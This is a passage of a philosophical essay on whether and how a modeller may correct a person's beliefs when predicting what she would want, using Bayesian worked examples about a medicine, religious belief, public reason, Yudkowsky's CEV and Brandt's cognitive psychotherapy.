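Where nobody knows the truth, correcting Ana towards "the truth as the modeller knows it" means correcting her towards the modeller's own posterior. The wary Ana and the modeller disagree about a number that neither of them got from the trial, and his figure replaces hers only because he is running the model.

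The next table applies most of these options to the same favourable report.

| Starting belief | Chance of harm before | Chance of harm after | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ana's own | 0.30 | 0.07 | Take it |
| Wary Ana's own | 0.90 | 0.60 | Refuse |
| Register of all new medicines | 0.30 | 0.07 | Take it |
| Register of similar drugs | 0.70 | 0.28 | Refuse |
| Equal shares of two possibilities | 0.50 | 0.14 | Take it |
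| Equal shares of three possibilities | 0.67 | 0.25 | Refuse |
| Simplicity, in the first language | 0.11 | 0.02 | Take it |
| Simplicity, in the second language | 0.89 | 0.57 | Refuse |
| Set of priors | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.02 to 0.60 | No verdict |

### Whose evidence, and which hypotheses

Bayesianism, as Dormandy remarks, does not define evidence. The modeller decides what to count as evidence, and this choice can matter as much as the prior. Suppose the original Ana's aunt says that the medicine made a neighbour ill. Perhaps she would tell such a story half the time if the medicine were harmful, and one time in ten if it were safe. The story then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the odds of harm after the trial from 1:14 to 5:14. This is a probability of 0.26, and Ana should refuse.

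If a modeller leaves out the aunt's story because she isn't a scientist, the effect is the same as giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. That amounts to a factual claim, which may be false, that she is just as likely to tell this story about a safe medicine as about a harmful one. It is better to include her story and argue openly about the ratio. The same holds for a village elder or a religious text, although people disagree much more deeply about the ratio in those cases.

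The modeller also has to ask how the evidence reached him. Suppose the manufacturer ran six trials and would publish one favourable report if it got any. A safe medicine would almost certainly produce at least one. A harmful medicine would do so with probability 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 0.62. The likelihood ratio is then 0.62 instead of 1/6, and Ana's chance of harm falls only from 0.30 to 0.21, so she should still refuse. If the same report had come from five trials, her chance of harm would have fallen to 0.19 and she should have accepted.

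Someone also has to list the hypotheses. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites in a country and suspect a secret weapons programme. If the inspectors found residue everywhere they looked, they would start to suspect their instruments. A Bayesian model can represent this change only if its list included faulty instruments from the start. Leaving a hypothesis off the list has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero, since no evidence can raise its probability.

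Ana may learn that some medicines harm only people with a certain gene, a possibility that had never occurred to her. Vallinder calls this kind of change awareness growth. Conditionalization doesn't cover it, because she had no earlier probability for the new hypothesis. Vallinder argues that the rational constraints on such changes are much weaker. She could have set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but she couldn't have said how likely a favourable report would be if that were true.

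The physicists' strategy of agreeing before anyone knows the answer offers some protection. A modeller can publish his list of hypotheses and his rules for admitting evidence before he runs the model, and let Ana add to both. He would then find it harder to exclude the aunt's evidence after noticing that it changes the verdict. But if Ana and the modeller reject each other's witnesses, they may not be able to agree on the rules.

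### Whether evidence supports one answer or several

After one favourable report, the wary Ana is at 0.60 and the original Ana is at 0.07. Whether either of them is mistaken depends partly on which of two views of evidence is right. According to uniqueness, a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief in any claim, while according to permissivism it may support several. A Bayesian who accepts uniqueness needs a single correct prior, since otherwise two people could have the same evidence, update perfectly, and still differ. Vallinder thinks that most Bayesians accept some constraints on priors beyond the laws of probability, but not enough to leave only one prior.

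A defender of uniqueness can object that if the evidence supported 0.07 just as well as 0.60, it seems the wary Ana could choose between them by tossing a coin, which is a bad way to decide whether a medicine is dangerous. She can answer that, given her own beliefs, she expects 0.60 to be more accurate than 0.07 by any strictly proper score, and that she can grant the original Ana is reasonable without having any reason to copy her. This explains why she doesn't toss the coin, but it gives the original Ana no reason to move towards 0.60, and it doesn't answer Hanson's question about where the wary Ana's prior came from.

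The main difficulty for uniqueness is that nobody has found a general way to identify the correct prior. Equal shares and simplicity were attempts to do so, and each produced opposite verdicts about the same medicine. Defenders can reply that a correct prior may exist even if nobody knows it, but a modeller can't use an unknown prior to correct Ana. Two modellers who accept uniqueness may also have different priors in mind, and each will then consider the other's model mistaken.

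Under uniqueness, the modeller may call the wary Ana's 0.60 a mistake if he can show that the evidence supports a lower number, even though she has updated perfectly. Under permissivism, he may call it a mistake only if her beliefs conflict with one another, she has ignored evidence she accepts, or her prior lies outside the range that reasonable people could hold. Her beliefs are consistent and she has not ignored such evidence, so he would have to show that 0.90 was an unreasonable prior. On either view, he can improve the beliefs of the original Ana, who hasn't read the report, because she already accepts everything needed to reach 1/15.

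Uniqueness therefore allows more correction but makes neutrality of justification harder to achieve, because the modeller has to defend one particular prior without assuming that his side of the dispute is right. He may be able to do this if he has a good register of medicines. For questions more like Joyce's third urn, permissivism is the safer assumption, because it doesn't require him to treat a person as mistaken based on a prior he can't defend to her.

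### Reporting the range over which a verdict holds

A modeller who can't justify one prior can still show how much depends on it. Ana prefers the medicine when the chance of harm is below 0.20, or in odds, below 1:4. If *h* is her chance of harm before the report and *L* is the likelihood ratio, she should take the medicine whenever

$$\frac{h}{1-h} \times L < \frac{1}{4}.$$

With the published ratio of 1/6, this holds for every prior below 0.60. The modeller can also vary how much he trusts the trial. The next table keeps the rate of favourable reports for safe medicines at 90% and shows the highest rate of favourable reports for harmful medicines at which Ana would still not prefer to refuse.

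| Chance of harm before the report | Highest rate of favourable reports for harmful medicines |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | Any rate |
| 0.30 | 52.5% |
| 0.50 | 22.5% |
| 0.60 | 15% |
| 0.70 | 9.6% |
| 0.90 | 2.5% |

The modeller can report the conditions under which Ana would want the medicine, rather than just that she would want it. She would want it if she started below 0.60 and the published error rates are right, or if she started at 0.30 and harmful medicines get favourable reports less than 52.5% of the time. He should also report how the conclusion depends on her utilities, because the limit of 1:4 comes from the value of 80 that she puts on refusing. For the reluctant Ana, who values refusing at 95, the limit is 1:19, and one report is enough only if she started below about 0.24.

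If everyone in a dispute falls inside the range, they don't have to settle whose prior is right, and the verdict is nearly belief-neutral. If some people fall outside it, the calculation shows what kind of evidence might bring them inside. Two more favourable reports would raise the limit on the prior from 0.60 to 0.98, which is enough to include the wary Ana. More reports of the same kind would only make the suspicious Ana more certain of harm, so the modeller would do better to find out whether the manufacturer has been hiding trials.

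## Deciding which beliefs may be corrected: religion, morality and tradition

Evidence about hidden trials could bring the suspicious Ana's beliefs closer to the modeller's, because both think it matters whether a manufacturer hides trials. People who disagree about religion often don't agree on which evidence matters. Suppose a devout Ana has read the trial report and accepts that the chance of harm is 1/15. She still refuses the medicine, because it contains a protein from human blood and her church teaches that God forbids taking blood into the body.

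If God has given no such command, taking the medicine is worth about 93.3 to her and refusing is worth 80. If he has, taking it would be a betrayal, with a utility of −400, and refusing is still worth 80. Taking the medicine would gain her about 13.3 in the first case and lose her 480 in the second. Refusing is therefore better whenever the probability of the command is above 1/37, or about 2.7%, and she puts that probability at 95%.

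An atheist modeller who replaces her 95% probability that there is a command with his own 0.1% will conclude that she would want the medicine, while one who lowers it only to 10% will conclude that she would still refuse. Evidence alone would change her answer only if it were more than 684 times as probable without a command as with one. What she "would want" therefore depends almost entirely on whether the modeller may replace her starting belief.

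### The believer's objection

The devout Ana can object that the woman who takes the medicine isn't a better-informed version of her. In Ana's view, that woman has lost a truth, so what the woman wants is no guide to what Ana wants. An atheist would say much the same if Ana's church modeled him with the beliefs of someone who had seen a vision, and then told him that he really wanted to spend his mornings in prayer.

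Fred has no such complaint, because he and his helper agree that opening the boxes would show where the diamond is. He can therefore accept that the helper knows something he doesn't. Ana, who is devout, believes that people learn God's commands through revelation, which her tradition preserves and which she accepts in faith. The modeller has no other way of testing beliefs about those commands that she would recognise.

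He might answer that the Ana in the model is the better judge because she has held both outlooks, but De Cruz's *Religious Disagreement* gives reasons to doubt this. De Cruz imagines Catherine, an atheist philosopher who becomes a theist. Conversion changes what people care about as well as what they believe, and it usually comes from a mixture of friendships, personal needs and other causes that have little to do with whether the new beliefs are true. So Catherine can't assume that she is now a better judge, and neither can someone who loses her faith. But De Cruz finds the causes of people's original beliefs, such as their parents' religion, no more reliable, so the devout Ana gains no special authority from having believed first.

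### Assuming a secular view, or only harming a religious one

People who call the standard biased against religion may mean that it lacks neutrality of effect, because believers lose more of their beliefs under it than others do. Or they may mean that it lacks neutrality of justification, because nobody can defend it without assuming that revelation doesn't happen. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls made a similar distinction about political institutions. He thought a just state could aim to favour no religion, but could not avoid affecting which religions keep their members.

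A standard that assumes a secular view would be harder to excuse, and the philosopher Alvin Plantinga gives believers an argument that this one does. Critics of religion often say that it is irrational to believe in God without evidence. In *Bayesian Coherentism and Rationality*, Plantinga asks what they mean by "irrational". They might mean that believers neglect a duty to have arguments for their beliefs, but he denies that such a duty is self-evident. He also asks what Bayesians mean by the word, and rejects their betting argument with the familiar objection that people can decline to bet.

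Rationality can also mean that a person's mind is working as it should. Plantinga borrows an example from William James, in which a seriously ill person is more confident of recovery than the statistics justify. Perhaps a properly working mind becomes optimistic in a crisis because optimism helps the person survive. If so, the person is rational in this sense even though the belief goes against the evidence.

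Plantinga applied this idea to religion in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000). He holds that belief in God can be properly basic, meaning that a person may hold it without inferring it from other beliefs, as with a memory of having breakfast. He argues that if God exists, God probably gave people a faculty that produces this belief when it works well, and that if God doesn't exist, the belief probably has a less reliable source. If he is right, we can't decide whether the devout Ana's faith is a fault in her thinking until we decide whether God exists, so a baseline that counts it as a fault would lack neutrality of justification.

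But people can defend almost any belief this way. The islander could say that he has a faculty for recognising the wisdom of the elders. A modeller who exempts every belief defended this way will correct very little, and one who exempts only some has to decide which faculties exist.

Plantinga's argument also works better against people who demand arguments for God than against Bayesian updating, which doesn't require the devout Ana to infer her belief from anything. It lets her start with a high prior and, as Dormandy argues, treat her experiences as evidence.

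Richard Swinburne, a Christian philosopher, uses Bayes' theorem to argue that God probably exists. In *The Existence of God* (1979), he gives theism a fairly high prior because he considers one being with unlimited power and knowledge a simple hypothesis. He then argues that an orderly universe, conscious creatures and religious experiences are all more probable if God exists than if he doesn't. J. L. Mackie also weighed probabilities in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) but reached the opposite conclusion, partly because he found it very improbable from the start that a bodiless mind could act just by willing things.

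Suppose two such people agree that the evidence as a whole is 20 times more probable if God exists than if God does not. The one who starts with a probability of 0.10 that God exists ends at 0.69, and the one who starts at 0.001 ends at 0.02. Both have followed the rule, so following it doesn't require assuming that either of them is right.

People may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. Swinburne's principle of credulity holds that if something seems present to a person, it probably is, unless she has reason to doubt it. De Cruz points out that a Shinto priestess who senses spirits entering her shrine can use this principle just as a Christian can. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann found that American evangelicals learn through practice to tell God's voice from their own thoughts. They often remain unsure about particular experiences, and one acknowledged that what seems to be the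 spirit is sometimes only an effect of something eaten at lunch.

If religious practice would produce religious experiences equally often whether or not God exists, the likelihood ratio of those experiences is 1. A believer who thinks practice teaches people to notice something real, as musicians learn to hear a wrong note, will choose a much higher ratio. A modeller who sets the ratio to 1 for all religious experience, or starts everyone from his own low prior for God's existence, has assumed a secular view and shouldn't present the result as what Bayesian updating requires.

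### Faith that does not wait for more evidence

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), James argued that people may believe without waiting for proof, but only when the evidence can't settle the matter, the stakes are high, and each option seems possible to them. They must also be unable to put off the choice, because not choosing has the same effect as choosing one side. James observed that gaining truth and avoiding error are separate aims, and that a person who never risks a mistake will miss some truths.

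Lara Buchak's account in *Faith and Rational Deference to Authority* is more exact and also covers people whose evidence has turned against them. She argues that having faith in a claim means committing to take risks on it without regard for further evidence, and following through even if evidence against it appears. Moses, for example, could never have led his people out of Egypt if he had reconsidered each time the pharaoh changed his mind. Buchak assumes that the believer still updates her probabilities by conditionalizing, and the believer's faith affects only whether she acts on them.

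An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Ruth is 80% sure that a religious tradition is true. Life in a religious order would be worth 100 to her if the tradition is true and nothing if it is false, while an ordinary life would be worth 70 either way. She knows she has a 30% chance of coming across troubling evidence if the tradition is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Such evidence would lower her confidence in the tradition to 60%.

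If Ruth joins but keeps the question open, she will leave when the troubling evidence comes, because staying would then be worth only 60. This plan is worth 84 to her overall, compared with 80 for staying whatever happens, so she does better to keep the question open, in line with Good's theorem. But suppose that a life of steady commitment is worth 120 if the tradition is true. Committing is then worth 0.8 × 120 = 96. Even when the troubling evidence comes, staying is worth 0.6 × 120 = 72, slightly more than leaving.

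Ruth has lowered her probability exactly as Bayes' rule requires and stays because she values steadfastness, though a modeller might think she has ignored the evidence. Correcting her beliefs by the same evidence would change nothing. A second, independent piece of evidence against her faith would lower her probability to 0.36, and she would leave. This fits Buchak's view that people can rationally abandon a faith when the evidence against it becomes strong enough. But if the modeller gives Ruth a secular prior, she will leave at once, so Buchak's account protects commitments but not starting beliefs.

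Buchak treats deference to religious authority in the same way. It can be rational to follow a priest, a text or a tradition against one's own reasoning if the authority seems reliable, one's own reasoning is far from conclusive, and commitment brings benefits that wavering would destroy. She compares this to a student whose answer differs from his physics professor's and who assumes that the mistake is his. This would justify much of what the devout Ana does, but not the islander's trust in his elders if no failure of theirs could ever shake it, since Buchak's believer can lose faith in an authority.

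In *Belief in a Fallen World*, Pasnau (2018) defends people who believe something even though they recognise that their total evidence makes it more likely false than true. He describes a Christian student who wouldn't study philosophy because she was unwilling to risk her faith. He thinks her attitude might be defensible if belief in God has a value of its own. Such belief commits her to the existence of perfect goodness, for example, and it often connects a person to her family and history. Pasnau thinks these values can make religious belief permissible, but not obligatory, as long as the contrary evidence isn't strong enough to make the religion absurd.

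If Pasnau is right, correcting the student's belief would take away something she wants, and the model should count that as a loss. But he limits his argument to full belief and suspects that probabilities should follow the evidence more closely. A modeller could accept his argument and still give the student a low probability that God exists, provided the model allowed for her wish to keep believing.

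### Public reason

Rawls called the sources of reasonable disagreement the burdens of judgement. On hard questions the evidence is complex and conflicting, people weigh the same considerations differently, and their whole experience of life affects how they judge. Careful and honest people will therefore go on disagreeing about religion even when none of them has reasoned badly. Rawls concluded that citizens should justify the basic terms of their political life by reasons that others can reasonably accept. He called this public reason. Such reasons can draw on common sense and the uncontroversial findings of science, but not on claims that a religion is true or false.

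By this test, a modeller could use the trial report to correct the original Ana's belief about the medicine, but couldn't replace the devout Ana's 95%. The rule is clear and fairly attractive, but Rawls meant it for laws that the state enforces, and a friend who is only guessing what Ana would want doesn't owe the public a justification. It applies more naturally to a machine that acts for millions of people. The rule is also hard to apply where a religion makes claims that science can test. If a church teaches that prayer cures pneumonia, its members will not regard a trial that finds otherwise as uncontroversial.

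Later liberals disagree about how far to idealise the people they address justifications to. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gerald Gaus requires that each person have sufficient reasons of her own, which can include religious ones. He counts the reasons she would recognise after a respectable amount of good reasoning, rather than after perfect reasoning with full information. His approach would correct the devout Ana if she had misread her church's teaching, but it wouldn't make her an atheist. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), addresses justification only to people who already accept basic liberal ideas, such as fair cooperation among free and equal citizens. This makes agreement easier to reach, but it may leave out the islander, whose agreement was the hardest to obtain.

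### Whether the standard belongs to one culture

The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande of central Africa consulted an oracle by asking a question and giving poison to a chicken. They took the answer from whether the bird lived or died. If two answers conflicted, they might say that the poison was bad or that witchcraft had interfered. A Bayesian would want to know how often the oracle was right. In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), the philosopher Peter Winch argued that judging the oracle this way treats it as a poor scientific experiment, although it has a different role in Zande life. In his view, a European who presses the Azande about the contradictions misunderstands them.

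Alasdair MacIntyre argued more generally in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that standards of rationality belong to particular traditions, that nobody can judge between traditions from outside all of them, and that liberalism has itself become a tradition.

This charge has some merit, particularly against the assumption that everyone has, or should have, a numerical probability for every claim. It is less convincing against the broader idea that people should base their beliefs on evidence. The Azande asked the oracle about practical matters such as illness and journeys, and presumably wanted true answers.

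People disagree about how far to trust evidence over tradition within cultures as well as between them. Doubts about inherited belief also arise outside the modern West. De Cruz describes how al-Ghazali, a Muslim theologian writing around 1100, noticed that Christian, Jewish and Muslim children grew up to hold the religion they were raised in. He saw that his own faith might also be an accident of birth, and set out to find firmer grounds for it. Respect for authority is equally widespread. Buchak finds arguments for deferring to a tradition or its teachers in Augustine, Maimonides, al-Ghazali himself and the Confucian philosopher Xunzi.

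A modeller should also apply al-Ghazali's question to himself. De Cruz cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford graduate students tended to accept a technical distinction about meaning that Harvard ones tended to reject. Cohen admitted that he accepted it, in some sense, because he had studied at Oxford. If a modeller discounts the devout Ana's prior because of her upbringing, he should also discount his own because of his education.

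### How CEV treats believers

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, al-Qaeda programmers settle on extrapolating what people would want as advice that even an atheist would follow. They would also want the atheist to include everyone in the world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky notes that only about a quarter of humanity is Muslim, so the programmers would want the machine to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to come to see Islam as true.

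The programmers might be tempted to look at the result before letting the machine act on it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would inspect the outcome and either approve or stop it. If the programmers need such a judge, he would advise them to set up many safeguards, because he doesn't want them to discover that "we'll all end up as atheists". He would rather they imagined that Islam would triumph and left the machine alone.

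A believer may reasonably find this remark alarming. It suggests that Yudkowsky expects the procedure to end in atheism, and that the programmers' consent depends on their expecting something else. He replies that the same rule binds him, since he must not interfere with a running machine to get the outcome he prefers. He also argues that a future isn't necessarily bad because it horrifies people. Most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and he asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future.

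The al-Qaeda programmers may have accepted extrapolation only because they expected it to lead to Islam. If it led everyone to atheism, they could conclude that the procedure was faulty. The two physicists were in a better position because they had agreed beforehand on what each result would show.

Yudkowsky's treatment of people who refuse to consider that they might be wrong raises a related problem. Suppose Fred won't discuss the possibility that the diamond is in box B, or what should happen if it is, but would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition on this matter "muddled", his term for conflicting wants. This matters because, in his sketch of how to combine people's wishes, muddled opposition counts for less.

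A want isn't muddled just because the person refuses to consider being wrong. Fred's indignation also matters, because it shows that he wanted the diamond and not just the box he chose. Ana, who is devout, may have no such conflict. If she somehow learned that there had never been a command, she might feel cheated of the medicine, or she might be glad that she had been faithful to what she believed. A modeller can't call her muddled without finding out which, and waiting won't help, because nothing in her life will show whether there was a command as plainly as an empty box would show Fred that he chose wrongly.

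People who discuss CEV online have argued about whether believers' extrapolated wants would contradict their present ones. Optimists expect broad agreement on not interfering with others, and doubt that religious extremists' values would survive reflection. Sceptics answer that many people today want to convert others, either because their faith commands it or to save them from hell. They ask whether optimists expect extrapolation to overturn as many of their own cherished values as of other people's. If not, the optimists may be assuming that everyone else would come to agree with them. If inconsistency is a reason to expect an extremist's values to change, it is also a reason to expect almost everyone's to change, since few people's values are fully consistent.

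The sceptics' challenge is a good test of bias, but it doesn't show that the optimists are wrong. A man who wants to convert his neighbour only to save him from hell would lose that reason if he stopped believing in hell, and would try harder if he came to believe in it more firmly. The dispute is therefore partly about which religious beliefs would survive correction, and neither side can claim to know that in advance.

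Yudkowsky says that CEV has no moral authority, and that he would have no obligation to change his own opinions if its result contradicted them. This gives believers more freedom than they might expect, since by the same standard the devout Ana may learn the model's result and deny that it represents her.

### Moral beliefs and mixed claims

The modeller may correct Ana's probabilities but leaves her utilities alone, so he first has to decide where her moral beliefs belong. "Cruelty is wrong" belongs among her probabilities if it states a fact, and among her utilities if it expresses an attitude.

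This choice can favour a secular outlook without anyone intending it. A modeller will probably treat a secular person's opposition to cruelty as something she wants, so he will never correct it. The devout Ana's opposition to taking blood depends on a claim about God, so he will treat it as a belief and may remove it. Pasnau gives a reason to object to this difference. He argues that there is almost as little evidence for objective moral facts as for God, and that anyone who rejects God for lack of evidence should apply the same rule to moral facts. A secular person can answer that she simply wants less cruelty, whether or not there are moral facts, but then the devout Ana may answer that she simply wants to live as her church teaches.

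Bayes' rule isn't much help even with moral claims that a modeller treats as factual. To use it, he would have to say how probable some observation is if kicking dogs is wrong, and how probable the same observation is if kicking dogs isn't wrong. A dog seems just as likely to yelp either way, so the yelp has a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who thinks people's moral feelings detect moral facts could treat widespread disgust as evidence. He would then have to say how reliable those feelings are, and people who disagree about a practice will probably disagree about that too.

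When a questioner worried that CEV might override rights that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, Yudkowsky replied that the machine would have to learn about such rights from people, because their perception of them "isn't recorded anywhere else". He refuses to write a bill of rights into the machine himself because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. That caution is admirable, but his reply still assumes that moral knowledge is recorded only in people, whereas a believer would say that God has recorded these rights in scripture.

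Many claims mix fact and value so closely that the modeller can't classify them as purely one or the other. Suppose two visitors to a temple see worshippers lying face down before a teacher, and both call the practice degrading. They assume the worshippers have no choice and feel humiliated. Interviews then show that the worshippers come freely and feel honoured. One visitor withdraws her judgement, but the other says the practice is worse than he thought, because it has taught people to feel honoured by their own humiliation.

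Both visitors have accepted the same facts. The modeller can correct their beliefs about the worshippers' feelings, but he can't work out from this what they should think of the practice, because they disagree about what makes something degrading. If he decides that "degrading" means "unwelcome to the people involved", he has taken the first visitor's side.

Religious claims often mix fact and value. De Cruz reports an experiment by Larissa Heiphetz and colleagues, who asked participants whether two people who disagreed could both be right. Participants said yes about opinions and no about facts, but adults were about evenly split on religious questions. De Cruz thinks that religious beliefs are partly factual and that nobody can neatly separate the factual part from the values. If someone says we should love our neighbours because it pleases God, her reason is a factual claim about what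 pleases God. A modeller who removes this claim also removes her stated reason for being kind, although she may have others.

Moral reasons can also affect what a person is willing to believe. Pasnau considers a theft victim whose only evidence that a particular man stole her bicycle is racial statistics. He thinks it may be noble of her to refuse to believe the man guilty, even if the statistics are strong. A modeller who assigns her a high probability that he is guilty, and then infers that she would want him punished, leaves out her reason for refusing.

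### Three replies to the devout Ana

A defender of the Bayesian baseline can reply that neutrality of justification is enough. Some people will lose beliefs under any standard, so the devout Ana can fairly ask only for one that doesn't assume she is wrong. Bayesian updating is such a standard, as Swinburne's use of it suggests, but it needs a prior. The model predicts that Ana would refuse the medicine if her own prior of 0.95 that God has given the command is used, and that she would take it if the atheist's prior of 0.001 is used. Nobody can defend the atheist's prior to her without taking a side on whether God has given the command. If the modeller uses every prior held by people in the dispute, he gets no single prediction. The most he can report is that she would refuse unless the chance of a command is below one in 37.

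The modeller could instead correct the devout Ana only by standards she already uses. Suppose her church's written teaching forbids transfusions of whole blood but leaves proteins extracted from blood to each member's conscience, and she has misremembered it. She would want to know this, and once she did, she might take the medicine with her faith intact. MacIntyre's account of traditions allows for larger corrections of this kind. He thinks a tradition can run into problems it cannot solve by its own standards, and that its members may then see that a rival tradition explains the failure better. But if the devout Ana has remembered the teaching correctly, the modeller would leave her refusal as it is, even if the teaching is false. The modeller could also use evidence to correct the religious beliefs of people who think those beliefs should follow the evidence, and surveys can show how many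 believers think this.

The modeller could also ask the devout Ana what she would want if she were wrong about the command. She may say she would want the medicine. That want is conditional on her being wrong, so she can state it without giving up any belief. She may instead say she would still rather have stayed loyal to her church, which shows that the belief matters less to her refusal than he supposed. If she won't answer, he should record that he doesn't know rather than answer for her.

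A conditional want leaves open whether its condition holds. If the modeller decides that there is no command and gives her the medicine because she "would want" it, he has still replaced her belief with his own. Conditional wants are mainly useful for finding options that are good either way. Suppose a laboratory can make the protein without human blood, and this version is worth 88 to her whether or not God has forbidden blood. In both cases it is better than refusing, so the judgement that she would prefer it is belief-neutral.

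| Reply | What the devout Ana would want | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality of justification is enough | Refuse with her own prior, take it with the atheist's, and no verdict across both | A prior that both sides accept |
| Correct her only by her own standards | Refuse, or perhaps take it if she has misremembered the teaching | A mistake that her own church would recognise |
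| Ask what she wants if she is wrong | Refuse if there is a command, and take it if there isn't, if that is her answer | A different answer from her |
| The same question, with a blood-free version available | The blood-free version in preference to refusing | A religious objection to that version too |

It is usually best to start by asking what she wants if she is wrong, because this respects her belief and may reveal an option that nobody has to argue about. If there is no such option, correcting her by her own standards can remove some mistakes without a dispute about God. Beyond that, the modeller should report the 2.7% threshold and admit that his method doesn't show which side of it she ought to be on.

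## Working out how wants change when beliefs change

When the modeller asks the devout Ana what she would want if there were no command, he assumes that she would keep her other wants after losing her belief in it. All the calculations so far assume something similar, since they change a probability and keep the utilities fixed. But people acquire many of their wants through their beliefs, and losing a belief may weaken or remove the wants that came with it.

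Suppose the original Ana, who puts the chance of harm at 0.30 and hasn't seen the trial report, lives in a close community where her neighbours refuse the medicine because they are certain it is harmful. She gives refusing 80 points, but 15 of those come from solidarity with her neighbours. Without that solidarity, refusing would be worth 65.

One modeller treats the solidarity as a by-product of the neighbours' error, because without the error they would have nothing to refuse together. He subtracts the 15 points for solidarity, which lowers the value of refusing to 65. Taking the medicine is worth 70, so he concludes that Ana should take it even at her original 0.30. Another modeller thinks Ana wants to stand by her neighbours whether or not they are right. He keeps the 15 points, so refusing is still worth 80, and he concludes that she should refuse.

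A third modeller might correct the neighbours' beliefs as well. In his model they all take the medicine, so solidarity adds its 15 points to taking it. But Ana's real neighbours will go on refusing it, so if she follows his advice she will break with them, even though the model counted solidarity as a reason to take the medicine.

| Treatment of the 15 points | Refusing | Taking it, at 0.30 | Taking it, at 1/15 |
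|---|---|---|---|
| Remove them as a by-product of error | 65 | 70 | 93.3 |
| Keep them as a want in its own right | 80 | 70 | 93.3 |
| Correct the neighbours too | 65 | 85 | 108.3 |

Whether the modeller removes or keeps the 15 points for solidarity matters only when the chance of harm is between 0.20 and 0.35. After the favourable report the chance is 1/15, so Ana should take the medicine either way. A modeller with good evidence may therefore never have to decide what kind of want her solidarity is. If the chance is 0.30, he does have to decide, and refusing is the better choice if he keeps more than 5 of the 15 points.

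### Wants that outlive their beliefs

A want can depend on an error in several ways. Miriam's wish for a vaccination depended on how much she thought it would reduce her risk of flu, so a modeller who corrected that figure could recalculate the vaccination's value to her. Other wants only begin with an error. A man takes up running because he has read that it cures asthma, and ten years later he loves running. Telling him that the claim was false removes his original reason, but he will probably keep running.

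In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes a man called Alfred who wants his new puppy to be happy. The puppy is actually a simple robot that isn't conscious. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about its happiness, but he would care about real puppies as much as before. The simple model handles this case well because all along he wanted a conscious animal to be happy.

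Betty, another of Carlsmith's characters, feels passionately about a cause, but she would reject the feeling if she learned that it came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice. She would object to the origin of her enthusiasm even if the cause were as good as she thinks, because she also wants to be a certain sort of person, and Bayesian updating would not produce that want.

Ana's solidarity could resemble either the runner's enjoyment or Betty's enthusiasm. The modeller can ask her whether she would still want to stand by her neighbours if she were sure they were wrong. She may say that loyalty means very little if it lasts only while other people are right, or that she would feel released. If she doesn't know, the modeller needs an account of how information affects wants.

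### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt gave an unusually detailed account of how wants change when beliefs change in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) explains that Brandt also proposed to define "good" by what a person would desire after this process.

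1. The person collects the propositions that the science of her day accepts, other factual claims that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic.
2. She selects the items that would affect particular desires of hers. News so depressing that it dulled her appetite for everything wouldn't count.
3. She represents each item to herself vividly and repeatedly, at suitable moments, such as when she feels the desire.
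4. Desires that fade away under this treatment are irrational. Those that survive are rational, and so are any new ones that it produces.

Brandt based this on the psychology of learning. He thought that people acquire many desires and aversions by association, and that repeatedly bringing the facts to mind can undo associations the facts don't support. A child bitten by one dog may grow up avoiding all dogs. If she pictures the many harmless dogs each time she feels afraid, the aversion should weaken. Besides generalisation from an untypical case like this one, Brandt listed desires that depend on false beliefs, desires that people copied from their parents or culture and would not have formed through direct experience, and desires exaggerated by early deprivation.

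He called the process value-free reflection because it is supposed to work through information alone. A therapist may not praise or shame Ana, offer her rewards, or tell her that loyalty to mistaken people is foolish. The therapist can have her picture how her neighbours came to their opinion, what the medicine does, and how they would treat her if she took it. If her solidarity falls from 15 points to 3, refusing is worth 68 and she should take the medicine at 0.30. If it falls only to 12, refusing is worth 77 and she should refuse. This approach is attractive because the modeller has to predict something about Ana but doesn't have to judge her loyalty.

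But a desire can survive Brandt's test because it is hard to change. Two people might acquire the same fear of dogs from the same sort of accident, and if only one of them can lose it, the other's fear counts as rational. Brandt accepted this consequence. In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the philosopher Adrian Piper argues that he confuses conditioning with reasoning, and that his test separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones without showing which are rational. This matters to a modeller because repetition itself, rather than the information repeated, may change a desire. A surgeon who has performed a thousand operations may feel less pity than she used to, and it is hard to say whether she has learned something about suffering or merely got used to it.

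The claim that Brandt's procedure is value-free is also too strong. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out that the procedure ranks thinking above intuition and self-scrutiny above spontaneity. Piper doesn't object to these rankings, because people can't reason together without them. Brandt's requirement that evidence be publicly accessible is harder to excuse. It excludes the devout Ana's experiences in prayer before the therapy begins, while a Bayesian can admit them and argue about their likelihood ratio. In a dispute about religion, Brandt's procedure therefore has less neutrality of justification than Bayesian updating, the rule it might replace.

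### The same fact in several forms

Brandt asks what someone would want after vividly representing the facts. A person has to represent a fact in some particular way, in words, numbers or pictures. Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that these can affect desire differently. If so, Brandt's question may have no single answer.

Among medicines like Ana's that receive a favourable report, one in fifteen is harmful. A therapist could tell her that fourteen out of fifteen are safe, show her a grid of fifteen faces with one shaded grey, or show her a photograph of a patient whom a similar medicine has hurt. All three are accurate, but the photograph may make her dread harm more and so lower the utility she assigns to being harmed, which the model has so far set at 0. If that utility falls below −200, taking the medicine is worth less than 80 and she refuses,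 even though she still puts the chance of harm at 1/15.

Brandt can't choose the form that gives her the right desire, since the procedure is meant to determine which desire is right. Requiring the most vivid form doesn't help much either. A picture of one injured patient is more striking than a picture of fourteen healthy ones, so vividness would favour the rarer outcome.

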